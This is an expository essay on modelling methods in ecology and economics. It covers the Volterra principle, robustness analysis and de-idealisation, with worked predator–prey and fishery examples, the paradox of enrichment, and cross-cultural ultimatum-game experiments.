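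Whether stable equilibria resist invasion depends on how similarly two species affect each other. If their effects are similar enough, the model has very many stable equilibria that no missing species can invade. Louis-Sarrola and Ros call this phase robust. In the fragile phase, every equilibrium that is stable for the species present can be invaded by a missing one. An ecologist who has found a stable mixture of species on paper therefore also has to check whether another species could invade it.

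Some model communities keep fluctuating and never settle. Arnoulx de Pirey (2025) explains in *Self-organized criticality in complex model ecosystems* that in models without space, the fluctuations eventually bring every species arbitrarily close to zero. The equations let a species recover from a billionth of an animal, but if they include even a small amount of chance in births and deaths, many species soon die out and the fluctuations stop. The endless fluctuations therefore depend on the seemingly harmless assumption that a population can include fractions of an animal. A model with space can sustain them more plausibly, because migration can rescue species that have died out locally.

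An equilibrium can also become impossible. Suppose two competing species change at the rates

dN₁/dt = N₁(1 − N₁ − 0.5N₂)

dN₂/dt = N₂(0.8 − N₂ − bN₁)

with numbers in hundreds. If b is 0.5, they can coexist at 80 and 40 animals. If a dry year raises b to 0.9, the equations for coexistence give about 109 and −18 animals. No population can be negative, so the second species declines towards extinction unless conditions change back in time.

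Eskin, Nguyen and Vural (2026), in *Feasibility as a moving target*, studied this danger for communities with any pattern of links, so their result doesn't depend on May's assumption that interactions are random. The size of fluctuation that makes such a loss nearly certain is inversely proportional to the number of species. Doubling the species therefore halves it, whereas May's limit on interaction strength falls by only about 30 per cent. Their measures also predicted fairly well which communities were fragile in simulations based on 98 real food webs and networks of species that benefit each other. The simulations used the same Lotka–Volterra equations as the analysis, so they tested its approximations but not the equations themselves.

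### How far the parallel goes

Economists and ecologists used unrelated mathematics to find that a system made of plausible parts need not be orderly. The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem shows that some group of rational people could produce almost any pattern of market demand, but it doesn't show how common such groups are. May's criterion gives the conditions under which nearly all large communities drawn in a certain way are stable, or nearly all are unstable. In economics, the trouble arises because incomes change with prices, and May's equations contain no counterpart to this.

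Many macroeconomists avoided the problem by assuming a representative agent, while many ecologists looked for the structure that makes real communities more stable than random ones. The ecologists' response is better because it leads to testable claims.

May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, noted that equations with yearly steps, used in ecology, also arise in economics, where they can produce the same cycles and irregular fluctuations. But to argue from May's 1972 criterion that a large economy must be unstable, an economist would first have to show that the links between its markets resemble random draws.

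## Checking that the result survives other false assumptions

Free entry eliminates profit in both Gordon's and Schaefer's fishery models, although they make different false assumptions about how a fish stock responds to fishing. Comparing them gives an economist some reason to think that the loss of profit doesn't come from either assumption. Philosophers call this kind of comparison robustness analysis. A result is robust if it still holds when modellers replace a model's false assumptions with different ones.

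The biologist Richard Levins made the case for the method in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He pointed out that even a very flexible model has artificial assumptions, so there is always room to doubt whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption and simplify the rest in different ways. If the models agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

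His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a wider range of conditions. He derived it separately from each of three models. The first had only two kinds of environment and assumed that every type of animal did equally well in the conditions that suited it best. The second had a continuous range of environments and gave the species a fixed total of fitness to spread over them. Both ignored genetics and looked for the best population, so the third followed a single gene with two variants.

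Levins also gave an example of a fragile result, that species with a higher growth rate r have smaller average populations. He reported that it could be derived from the logistic equation, where a high r also speeds up the decline of a population that has overshot its carrying capacity, K. But constant predation from outside can reverse the result. If K is 1,000 and predators take a tenth of the population each year, a population with r = 0.2 settles at 500 and one with r = 0.5 settles at 800.

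### The Volterra principle

The standard example of a robust result is Volterra's explanation of the Adriatic fish markets, that catching both species in proportion to their numbers raises the average number of prey and lowers that of predators. A pesticide that kills both species works in the same way as a fishing fleet. Take the worked case with 200 prey and 50 predators, and suppose a pesticide kills both at a rate of 0.1 a year. The growth rate of the prey falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the death rate of the predators rises from 0.2 to 0.3:

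dV/dt = 0.4V − 0.01VP

dP/dt = 0.001VP − 0.3P

The equilibrium is now 300 prey and 40 predators, so the poison increases the number of prey by half even though it kills prey. The equilibrium number of each species depends on the other's equation. The predators now need 300 prey to replace their losses, and the prey, which grow more slowly, can support only 40 predators. A poison that killed only predators would leave 300 prey and 50 predators, and one that killed only prey would leave 200 prey and 40 predators.

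In *Robustness Analysis* (2005), the philosopher Michael Weisberg used this case to turn Levins's idea into a procedure. A modeller should start with a varied group of models, find a result they share, and then look for the shared structure that produces it. The next step is to interpret the mathematics as the claim that if a real system has this structure, it will show this result, other things being equal. Finally, the modeller should vary the situation to find out what breaks the connection between structure and result.

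The models behind what ecologists now call the Volterra principle share a structure in which the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. Weisberg reports that the principle, unlike the endless cycles, still holds when the prey have a carrying capacity. It also holds when each predator can eat only a limited amount.

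The table shows what the same pesticide does to the equilibrium numbers in several versions of the worked case.

| Version of the model | Prey | Predators |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 200 → 300 | 50 → 40 |
| Carrying capacity of 10,000 prey | 200 → 300 | 49 → 38.5 |
| Carrying capacity of 240 prey | 200 → 192 | 8 → 0 |
| Carrying capacity of 1,000, and a predator eats at most four prey a year | 277 → 555 | 50 → 23 |
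| Carrying capacity of 10,000, and a predator eats at most four prey a year | 277 → 555 | 67 → 69 |
| Predators compete for territory (an extra −0.02P² in their equation) | 1,200 → 1,100 | 50 → 40 |
| Carrying capacity of 1,000, and predators live on other food (dP/dt = P − 0.05P² before spraying) | 600 → 440 | 20 → 18 |

With a carrying capacity of 240, the habitat cannot hold the 300 prey that the predators need after spraying. The predators die out, and the pesticide then keeps the prey at 192, slightly below their original number. That final number depends on how the modeller represents the pesticide. In the table, the pesticide adds a separate death rate for the prey, whereas Weisberg represents it by lowering r. In the logistic equation, a lower r also weakens the effect of crowding, so the prey would instead rise to 240.

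When a predator can eat at most four prey a year, the prey double in number, but the predators decline in one version and increase slightly in the other. In the version where the predators increase, the equilibrium is unstable. The two populations cycle around it, and their averages may differ from the equilibrium numbers, whereas in Volterra's equations they are equal.

Territorial predators are limited more by each other than by hunger. Spraying pesticide thins them out and eases the competition, so the survivors can manage on fewer prey, and both species decline. *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) applies the principle to any "negatively coupled" pair of species, meaning that more predators lead to fewer prey and more prey lead to more predators. Territorial predators fit that definition, yet the pesticide does not increase their prey. Weisberg's earlier wording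 is safer because it covers only cases where the predators' death rate is the main control on the number of prey, which is not true here.

Weisberg and Reisman found that the principle also holds in computer simulations that follow individual animals and include chance. The principle therefore does not depend on the assumption that a population can include fractions of an animal.

### A general proof

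In every row of the table except the last, the number of predators per prey animal falls. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, proved this weaker result for a whole class of models at once. Write g(V) for the growth rate per head of the prey when there are no predators, and φ(V) for the number of prey that each predator eats in a year. At equilibrium the prey's growth equals the number eaten, so

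P/V = g(V)/φ(V)

After spraying, each predator has to eat more for the predator population to replace its losses, so there must be more prey, which makes φ higher. Crowding keeps g from rising, and the pesticide lowers it. The ratio of predators to prey must therefore fall.

The proof assumes that predators eat more when prey are more common, and that the prey population doesn't grow faster per head when it is more crowded. It also assumes that the habitat can hold enough prey for the predators to survive the spraying. It doesn't require the exact formula for growth or hunting. But the proof doesn't cover the last two rows of the table, where the predators' growth depends on more than how many of these prey they eat.

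Räz points out that there is now just one general model, so this is no longer agreement among independent models. This is an improvement because the proof covers every formula for hunting that meets the conditions, while a modeller who has tried three formulas can always worry about a fourth.

### Why factories gather in one place

*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) argues that economists do much the same thing, usually without calling it robustness analysis. They spend a lot of time deriving known results from slightly different assumptions. They also tend to take a complaint about an unrealistic assumption seriously only if it comes with a model showing that the conclusion changes.

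Kuorikoski and colleagues sort a model's assumptions by their purpose. Substantial assumptions describe the cause the economist wants to understand, and the economist hopes they are roughly true. Galilean assumptions exclude other causes, and tractability assumptions make the mathematics manageable. If a result disappears when the economist changes a tractability assumption, the result was probably a product of the mathematics.

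Their example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. The model has two identical regions. Farm workers are divided equally between them and cannot move, while factory workers can. Larger factories produce more cheaply, and manufactured goods cost money to ship. When a factory opens in a region, its workers become customers for other factories, which attracts more factories. Competition and the need to supply farm workers in the other region encourage factories to spread out. Industry gathers in one region if shipping is cheap, large factories have a big cost advantage, and firms have a lot of power over prices.

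To avoid modelling a shipping industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. He also needed a particular formula for consumers' tastes. In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and co-authors replaced the melting with a linear transport cost, used a different formula for tastes, and still got the main result. Ottaviano and others got it again in later models that changed which kinds of labour a factory uses.

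Other features of Krugman's model were less robust. In the original, a small fall in shipping costs can make spread-out industry suddenly concentrate. The change becomes gradual if the growing region suffers from congestion or if firms differ from one another. An economist who relies on the model could therefore predict the direction of the change correctly but get its speed wrong.

The main result can also fail if farm goods are expensive to ship. Industry may then stay spread out even when manufactured goods are cheap to ship, because food costs more in the region that has to import it. Kuorikoski and colleagues don't count this against Krugman's explanation, since free shipping of farm goods was a Galilean assumption and dropping it revealed another cause. That is fair if the aim is to understand how industry concentrates. But a planner who wants to know whether a new motorway will draw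 factories out of a poor region still needs to know how much it costs to ship food.

The economic case has no counterpart to the general proof of the Volterra principle. Kuorikoski and colleagues expect such proofs to be rare, so economists usually have to test a result against a limited number of alternative assumptions. They also cannot rank those assumptions by realism here, because neither formula for tastes is obviously closer to the truth.

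### Why should agreement among false models count?

One objection is that false models may agree because they share a mistake. Orzack and Sober (1993) argue in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that if we know at least one of the models is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false, or don't know whether any is true, and then the result may be false too.

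They also argued that evidence favouring one model over another does not test a result that every model under test implies. For instance, records of a fish stock might show that Schaefer's growth law fits better than Gordon's, but testing whether free entry destroys profit requires data on what the boats earn.

Levins (1993) replied in the same issue of the journal with *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, objecting that models are not simply true or false as wholes. Each combines a core C, which the modeller believes or wants to test, with a variable part V that is there for convenience. If C and V₁ together imply the result R, and so do C and V₂, then C implies R as long as either V₁ or V₂ holds. If the alternatives for V cover every possibility, C implies R by itself. If they cover only a wide range of possibilities, C probably implies R in most cases. Levins thought this conclusion was unexciting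 as mathematics but might be good biology.

On this account, biologists who use robustness analysis still need observations, first to choose a plausible core and plausible alternatives, and later to test the predictions. Levins claimed strong support for a robust result only where biologists are also confident that the core is true. This answers the logical objection, but it makes nearly all the support for R depend on the evidence for C.

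Weisberg tries to explain where the rest of the support comes from. He agrees that robustness analysis does not itself confirm anything. But ecologists already know from experience that equations of this kind can represent growing and shrinking populations, and he thinks this "low-level confirmation" entitles them to read a mathematical dependence as a causal one. That seems to establish less than he wants, since it gives ecologists reason to think that a real population with the structure will behave as the equations imply. Whether a particular pest and its predator have the structure is a separate question, as Weisberg says.

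In *Buyer beware*, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) challenged the method in both biology and economics, noting that the two fields rely on heavily idealised models and value robust results to a similar degree. They concluded that the method is good for discovery but not for confirmation. Nobody ever replaces all the false assumptions in a family of models, so in their view a robust result cannot describe a real causal mechanism. They also thought the models are rarely independent, because the same people build them with the same tools and framework.

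One of Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's examples is a theorem that, under certain conditions, different kinds of auction bring the seller the same average revenue. The theorem still holds under many changes to its assumptions, but fails if the bidders' valuations of the item depend on one another. Another example is Henry Horn's model of how the mix of trees in a forest changes. Horn checked what happens if dead trees are not replaced at once, but did not check other false assumptions. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova would treat such models as templates of the form "in some situation, this feature causes that behaviour", which researchers still have to fill in with causes and test in each case.

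*Robustness Redux* (Odenbaugh 2013) later put the worry as a dilemma. If the new assumption is true, the modeller could have used it from the start and did not need robustness analysis. If it is another idealisation, the modeller has replaced one false assumption with another.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) accept in their reply, *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, that robustness analysis cannot replace empirical tests. But they think their critics ask too much of a model, because only reality contains no idealisations. By the same standard, a physicist who used a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would not be representing gravity at all. They regard the auction theorem as a success for the method, because economists learned from it that the result depends on an assumption they knew to be false. Horn checked only one of several false assumptions, and they think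 this could not have made his result credible.

Kuorikoski and colleagues point out that the assumptions of melting shipments and linear transport costs both capture the fact that shipping costs more over longer distances. Only the false parts of such assumptions need to be independent, meaning that nobody has a reason to expect them to distort the result in the same way. Kuorikoski and colleagues add that economists have an incentive to show that a rival's result is fragile, so a community of modellers will probably try a wider range of assumptions than one person would. The incentive helps less with assumptions that the rivals share, a point Kuorikoski and colleagues partly concede. Robustness analysis will not help if a whole field never questions its core assumptions.

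### Models are not bathroom scales

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that this defence draws on an appealing but misleading thought, that it would be a remarkable coincidence if so many different models were all wrong in the same way. If you step on several scales from different manufacturers and they all show 300 pounds, you should believe them, because your weight causes each reading and unrelated faults are very unlikely to produce the same number. But the number of pests in a field has no effect on what follows from a set of equations. The truth of a result does not explain why several models agree on it, so their agreement cannot support the result in the way that the scales' agreement supports the reading.

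Harris then examines the kind of independence that the 2010 argument requires. Suppose you know that spraying increases pests in real fields but have no idea why. The models are independent in the required sense only if learning that one of them implies this result doesn't change how likely you think it is that another does. But it obviously should. Both contain the same link between predators and prey, so if the first implies the result, the second probably does too.

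She also considers a version in which you already know that the link is what causes the increase. You then learn less about the second model from the first model's result, but usually still something, because the models also share other simplifications. Simulations of individual animals share fewer simplifications with Volterra's equations, but she sees a problem even there, because if at most one of two rival assumptions about hunting is adequate, the success of a model that uses one is a reason to doubt the other.

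Harris seems right that models are not like scales, and that it is a mistake to count each agreeing model as a separate piece of evidence. Her argument is weaker against what Levins wrote in 1993. He used agreement among models to rule out particular simplifications as the source of a result, not to argue that the result must be true, and he relied on other evidence for the core that the models share.

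Lehtinen, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, develops this more modest idea in a forthcoming article, *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*. Its first rule is that modellers should become more confident that a core assumption leads to a result when they derive the result from a new set of assumptions that includes the core one. Its second is that when they derive the result without some assumption, they should conclude that the assumption isn't needed. Lehtinen remarks that Harris's objection depends on the first rule, since Harris says that one successful derivation should make us expect another from the same core.

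In 2025, McLoone, Orzack and Sober raised the further difficulty that a new derivation cannot change a perfect reasoner's beliefs. Whether a result follows from a model is a matter of logic, and in standard probability theory a perfect reasoner already knows all the logical truths. Lehtinen answers that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. Volterra's contemporaries, for example, did not know what followed from his equations until he worked it out. This is a good answer, but it also shows that the gain from robustness is limited. By Lehtinen's own account, robustness alone gives a result only non-empirical support, and data can add to that only by supporting the assumptions from which the result follows.

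### Using a robust result

If a pest's numbers depend mainly on a predator that feeds on it, a farmer who sprays a poison that kills both will probably end up with more pests per predator. The farmer may well also end up with more pests in total, which is what matters for the crop, but that result is less robust.

The farmer then needs evidence that the predator controls the pest and that the pest is the predator's main food. Comparing plots with and without predators would help with the first, and examining what the predators eat would help with the second. On Isle Royale, this structure is only partly present, because the growth of the wolf population depends only weakly on its food supply. However many models the Volterra principle holds in, it would be an unreliable guide there.

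Weisberg adds that the user must show that nothing else interferes. A pesticide that wears off in a week, or predators that fly in from the next valley, could change the outcome without making the principle false. A trial in a few fields would test for many such causes at once. If a trial is possible, it is better evidence than another variation of the equations.

Another check is whether the result also follows from models without the core. Suppose sharks in the Adriatic lived entirely on other food and bred slowly, so that without fishing their numbers changed at the rate 0.2P − 0.01P². Let the smaller fish have a carrying capacity of 1,000 and otherwise grow and be eaten as in the worked case. If fishing removes both at a rate of 0.1 a year, the populations settle at 600 smaller fish and ten sharks. Without fishing, they settle at 600 smaller fish and 20 sharks. The proportion of sharks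 rises when fishing stops, as D'Ancona found, although the number of sharks in this model does not depend on the number of smaller fish.

D'Ancona's figures for the share of sharks in the markets therefore cannot show that Volterra's explanation is correct. When fishing stops, the smaller fish become scarcer in Volterra's model, but their number stays the same in the other. To choose between the models, someone would have needed an estimate of the number of smaller fish in the sea before and during the war.

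## Adding realism back into the model

Robustness analysis replaces some false assumptions with others that may be just as false. When modellers know a truer assumption, they can use it instead and see whether the result changes. Philosophers call this de-idealisation, and many have seen it as the main reason to trust a model that contains deliberate falsehoods.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin gave the standard version of this defence in his article *Galilean Idealization* (1985). He argued that a simplification does not prevent scientists from finding the truth if they can later add back what they left out. For example, the simplest law of gases assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Johannes van der Waals added one number for the size of the molecules and another for their attraction, and the new law fits real gases better. The two laws give almost the same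 predictions at low pressure and high temperature, so the correction also shows when the simple law is good enough.

McMullin took such successes as evidence that the original model had roughly captured the structure of what it described. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, criticizes this as an easy way out. The worry is reasonable, since the correction alone may account for the improvement. McMullin had addressed this by requiring that corrections not be ad hoc. If a modeller adds whatever number makes the prediction come out right, the improvement is no evidence for the original model.

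In 2002 Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober proposed a similar test, under which an idealisation is harmless if correcting it would barely change the predicted value. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, they used it to defend biologists' optimality models, which closely resemble the model of economic man.

An idealisation can pass this test for one result and fail it for another. In the worked case, leaving out a large carrying capacity for the prey barely changes the equilibrium, but the cycles continue forever only when it is left out. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, quote John Earman's rule for such cases, that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealisations are removed.

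### Why corrections are hard

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object that philosophers write as if modellers could simply undo their simplifications. Modellers often start with something simple, so they have no fuller description to return to. Volterra, for example, never had a complete account of the Adriatic to simplify. Knuuttila and Morgan describe four kinds of work that correcting a model may require, with examples from economics.

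Recomposing a model means putting back the causes it omitted. The phrase "other things being equal" can cover causes that the modeller assumes to be absent, negligible or constant, and modellers rarely list them all. These causes may also depend on one another. For instance, health economists who study why patients value the same state of health differently have to consider age, nationality and family circumstances, and cannot add them one at a time as if they were independent.

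Reformulating a model means changing its underlying mathematics. One standard model of saving has only two generations, workers and pensioners. Adding children would make it more realistic but harder to solve. The available data can also limit realism. If statistics appear at wide intervals, economists have to write the model as if everything happened at once, even if they believe that people act in sequence and that markets only tend towards equilibrium.

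Concretising means giving content to an abstract concept. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight gave economic man perfect knowledge and foresight. Taking these away again is difficult if, as Knight thought, probabilities can describe only some kinds of ignorance. He later compared his perfectly informed man to a slot machine, with no intelligence. Correcting the model would therefore also require giving this man the ability to reason.

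Situating a model means fitting it to a particular kind of case or place. Economists drew different supply-and-demand diagrams for racehorses and for fish, which spoil. To apply the diagram to labour, they also needed a new concept, "voluntary unemployment", for people who supposedly prefer leisure to work. Similarly, an anti-poverty programme that works in one place often does less well in another, so it has to be fitted again to each new place.

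Knuuttila and Morgan show convincingly that corrections need new theory and new data, but a correction can still be a useful check. If someone solves the model with three generations, economists will learn whether their earlier result depended on having only two.

### Checking without a complete description

Luo and Chua agree that no amount of correction will make a model describe the world completely, but they think McMullin asked only for gradual, partial corrections. In their view, we can place some trust in a model if it is close to a more realistic one, even if that one is also partly false. How close it has to be depends on the purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how the arms and legs swing, but not for studying facial expressions.

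Luo and Chua describe three ways to make the comparison and illustrate each with examples from physics. Intra-model de-idealisation changes a quantity within one family of models, as van der Waals did with the size of molecules.

Inter-model de-idealisation compares models built in different ways. Early models of black holes assumed strong symmetries and implied singularities, where gravity becomes infinitely strong. Physicists suspected that the singularities resulted from the symmetry assumptions. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities also occur without these assumptions, although they used a different definition of a singularity.

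Measurement de-idealisation means tracking the gap between a model's predictions and measurements as the model improves. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rotation of the moon's orbit, but the gap closed when Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation further. Niels Bohr's model of the atom had striking early successes, but physicists gave it up partly because gaps remained after many refinements.

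Luo and Chua say only that their account "perhaps" applies beyond physics. Intra-model checks carry over best to other fields. In the worked case, with a carrying capacity of 10,000, a small disturbance shrinks by only about a tenth in 20 years. The Lotka–Volterra model is therefore close enough to forecast the next 20 years, but not the next 300.

Checking models against each other is less reliable in economics and ecology than in physics. The different models of black holes all rest on general relativity, which physicists already trust. Economists had no such theory for ranking the formulas for consumers' tastes in Krugman's model and its successors. Ecologists are better off when they compare equations with simulations of individual animals, because they know that animals come in whole numbers.

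Checking a model against measurements works best when the same causes operate throughout. The moon follows the same laws in every century, but on Isle Royale a virus reduced the wolf population in one decade and inbreeding reduced it in another. Economists routinely study the part of their data that a model leaves unexplained, and Knuuttila and Morgan note that this often reveals missing causes. But there is less reason to expect the gap between model and data to keep shrinking as it did for the moon.

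### Economic man with a cost of thinking

The fishery model assumes that boat owners can effortlessly work out what fishing would earn. One correction is to suppose that each owner spends $100 a year on deciding whether to keep fishing. A boat then costs $2,100 a year instead of $2,000, and the open-access stock rises from 200 to 210 tonnes. This small change suggests that the original assumption is harmless if thinking is a fixed expense, but real people also decide how much thinking to do.

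Suppose an owner has to choose a fishing ground. A random choice would earn $160 less on average than the best ground. Each hour spent studying charts and past catches halves this expected loss, and an hour of the owner's time is worth $15.

| Hours of thinking | Expected loss from a poor choice | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $160 | $0 | $160 |
| 1 | $80 | $15 | $95 |
| 2 | $40 | $30 | $70 |
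| 3 | $20 | $45 | $65 |
| 4 | $10 | $60 | $70 |

The best choice is to think for three hours and accept an expected loss of $20. But to discover this, the owner has to know how quickly thinking reduces the expected loss and work out the table. If that takes another hour, the total cost rises to $80. A neighbour who thinks for two hours out of habit has a total cost of only $70.

Deciding how long to think about a problem takes time, as does deciding whether that first decision is worth making, and so on. The economist John Conlisk described this regress in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). When a modeller includes the time and effort needed to solve a problem, the result is a larger problem, and the model leaves out the time and effort needed to solve that one.

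The correction makes the owner behave more like a real person, but it also gives him a harder task than the original economic man had. He must still find the best fishing ground, and now he must also solve a problem about his own thinking.

A modeller can stop the regress by assuming that owners find the right thinking time at no cost. This applies the old idealisation to the choice of thinking time, where it may distort the results less. In the table, anyone who thinks for two to four hours comes within $5 of the best total. The modeller can therefore ignore mistakes about thinking time if there is evidence that real owners stay within that range.

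Herbert Simon offered another way out of the regress in 1955, when he suggested that people search until they find an option that is good enough. This works if their standard comes from habit or experience, but not if they have to work out the best possible standard. An economist who adopts Simon's account replaces economic man rather than correcting him, and psychologists later replaced him too, with prospect theory.

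### Predators that get full

In Lotka and Volterra's model, predators never get full and prey never run out of room. If only the prey's room is limited, the cycles in the worked case die out. Limiting the predators' appetite alone makes the cycles grow instead. If each predator can eat at most four prey a year, a small disturbance doubles in size about every nine years. Full predators ignore extra prey, so each prey animal is safer when there are more prey, and a prey population that has grown too large tends to grow further. An ecologist who made only one of these corrections would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how realism affects the model.

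With both corrections, the equations are

dV/dt = 0.5V(1 − V/K) − 4(1 − e^(−V/400))P

dP/dt = 0.4(1 − e^(−V/400))P − 0.2P

When prey are scarce, each predator eats about 0.01V prey a year, as in the original model. The number of predators is constant if each eats two prey a year, which happens when there are 277 prey. Giving the prey more food raises their carrying capacity, K.

| K | Prey at equilibrium | Predators at equilibrium | A small disturbance |
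|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 277 | 31 | Halves in about 7 years |
| 1,000 | 277 | 50 | Halves in about 50 years |
| 2,000 | 277 | 60 | Doubles in about 22 years |

The extra food supports more predators but no more prey at equilibrium. It also weakens the effect of crowding, because 277 prey take up a smaller share of the available room. Above a K of about 1,180, crowding can no longer make up for the predators' limited appetite, and the equilibrium becomes unstable. At a K of 2,000, the swings grow until the prey population cycles between about five and about 1,700 animals, with each cycle lasting about 41 years. A real population of five could easily die out by chance.

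Michael Rosenzweig found this effect in six different models and called it the *Paradox of Enrichment* (1971). He warned that people who enrich an ecosystem to get more food from it may destroy the species they want. The result is a robust theorem because all six models agree on it, though they all assume that predators compete only by using up each other's food.

Laboratory experiments partly support the theory. In 1973 Leo Luckinbill kept *Paramecium* and a predator, both single-celled, in a thickened liquid that slowed them down. Their numbers swung more and more widely until one species died out. When he halved the food for the *Paramecium*, the two species lived together for more than a month. In 2000 Gregor Fussmann and colleagues varied the flow of nutrients to algae and the tiny animals that eat them. A simple model correctly predicted which tanks would have steady numbers, cycles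 or extinction.

The paradox is harder to find in lakes. In 1990 Edward McCauley and William Murdoch reported that populations of water fleas and the algae they eat did not fluctuate more in nutrient-rich water. In 1999 McCauley and colleagues kept water fleas in nutrient-rich tanks without inedible algae. Some populations went through large cycles. Others in the same conditions had only small cycles, because the water fleas diverted energy away from producing young immediately. Rosenzweig's effect is therefore real, but details missing from his models can prevent it.

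### Generality, realism and precision

Each correction adds something to measure. In the 1966 article that introduced robust theorems, Levins wrote that a faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime. Even if a computer could solve the equations, he thought, the answer would mean nothing to us. He concluded that biologists cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at the same time.

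In Levins's account, many fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring a few organisms closely to make precise short-term predictions. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism, using Volterra's equations and hoping the errors would cancel out. Levins and Robert MacArthur gave up precision, and often predicted only which of two quantities would be larger.

Orzack and Sober replied in 1993 that the three aims need not conflict. Plutynski (2006) quotes their definitions. One model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it includes more of the variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it predicts exact values. Now compare two equations for a growing population:

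dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + αN²

The second is more realistic because it includes crowding. It is also at least as general, because it turns into the first when α is zero.

Levins answered that, to a biologist, zero differs in kind from other values. Someone has to look for crowding before including it, and even a tiny negative α gives a growing population an equilibrium that it would otherwise lack. He had also never claimed that the three aims always conflict. A poor model can improve on all three, but once the easy improvements are gone, a large gain in one usually requires some loss in another. Extra detail can even make a model less realistic. For example, a plant model that lists zinc and magnesium as the only nutrients implies that nitrogen doesn't matter.

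In *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, Odenbaugh (2003) also defends Levins. He argues that Orzack and Sober's objection fails because Levins was writing about what people with limited abilities can build, as well as the formal properties of equations. This seems right. Modellers do run into the trade-off, even though nothing in mathematics forces it. Levins observed in 1993 that very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not been noticeably more precise than simpler ones.

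Orzack and Sober also doubted the value of qualitative models. Justus (2005), in *Qualitative Scientific Modeling and Loop Analysis*, defends them with a method Levins developed, which uses only the direction of each effect. Suppose predators reduce prey, prey increase predators, and extra prey slow the growth of their own population. The equilibrium is then stable, whatever the size of these effects. But when predators can get full, extra prey may speed up that growth instead. This depends on the balance between crowding and the predators' appetite, which someone has to measure.

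### A detailed local model or a simple general one

*The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* uses three case studies to argue that the best way to handle a related trade-off depends heavily on context. The same is true here. Suppose fertilising a lake would raise K from 1,000 to 1,100. With the numbers above, the equilibrium would remain stable. But if 15 per cent of the predators die each year instead of 20 per cent, the equilibrium is stable only up to a K of about 1,056, so the fertiliser would set off the swings.

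The manager can learn of the danger from Rosenzweig's general result, but not how close this lake is to it. A detailed model of the lake can help if the manager can measure the death rate accurately enough and test the model on years not used to build it. Without those measurements, the detailed model is the worse choice, because its forecasts would look precise but rest on guesses. The manager would do better to rely on the general result, add the fertiliser in small steps and watch for growing swings.

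An official predicting how a fuel tax will affect one port can ask the boat owners how they decide whether to fish and build a model around their answers, even if that model would fail in the next port. A ministry setting the tax for 200 ports probably cannot interview every owner, so it has more reason to start with a model that assumes owners simply compare costs and earnings. But it should trust that model only to predict whether the fleet will grow or shrink, not how many boats will leave each port.

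## Testing the rational agent against observed choices

A ministry that assumes boat owners simply compare costs and earnings is relying on economic man. Experimenters have been comparing his choices with those of real people since the 1940s. Their results bear on three claims that economists often make together:

- People care only about their own gain.
- Their choices are consistent.
- Markets behave as if people were both selfish and consistent.

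Any of these may be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

### Dividing ten dollars

The ultimatum game tests whether people are selfish. A proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. If they are dividing $10 in whole dollars, a selfish responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, and a selfish proposer who knows this offers $1.

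*An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining* (1982), by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, reported the first experiment, in which 21 pairs of players divided sums of up to ten German marks. According to Falk, in *Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, the average offer was 37 per cent, and the most common offer was half. A week later, experience had lowered the average offer to 32 per cent, slightly closer to the prediction, but responders still gave up money by rejecting five of the 21 offers.

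Nearly all the players in later experiments were university students, so nobody knew whether their behaviour was typical. In *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues took the game to 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers, where 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Students' average offers are usually 40 to 45 per cent, but the averages in these societies ranged from about 25 to 57 per cent.

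| People | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | Not known, because responders saw invented offers |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 |

The selfish model predicts that proposers will make tiny offers, but such offers were not common in any society. Responders behaved more as the model predicts. The Machiguenga rejected only one offer, although more than three-quarters of their offers were below 30 per cent. Henrich and colleagues judge that the selfish model predicts responders' behaviour accurately in about half the societies. The evidence is weak for some of these, such as the Aché, who received hardly any low offers.

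A high offer can still be selfish if the proposer fears rejection. Suppose he thinks a responder is certain to accept 40 per cent and has a two-in-three chance of accepting 10 per cent. Either offer then earns him 60 per cent of the money on average. Henrich and colleagues used the actual rejections to estimate which offer would have earned the most in each society. Wherever they could make this estimate, the average offer was higher than the most profitable one, though the difference was statistically clear in only about half the cases.

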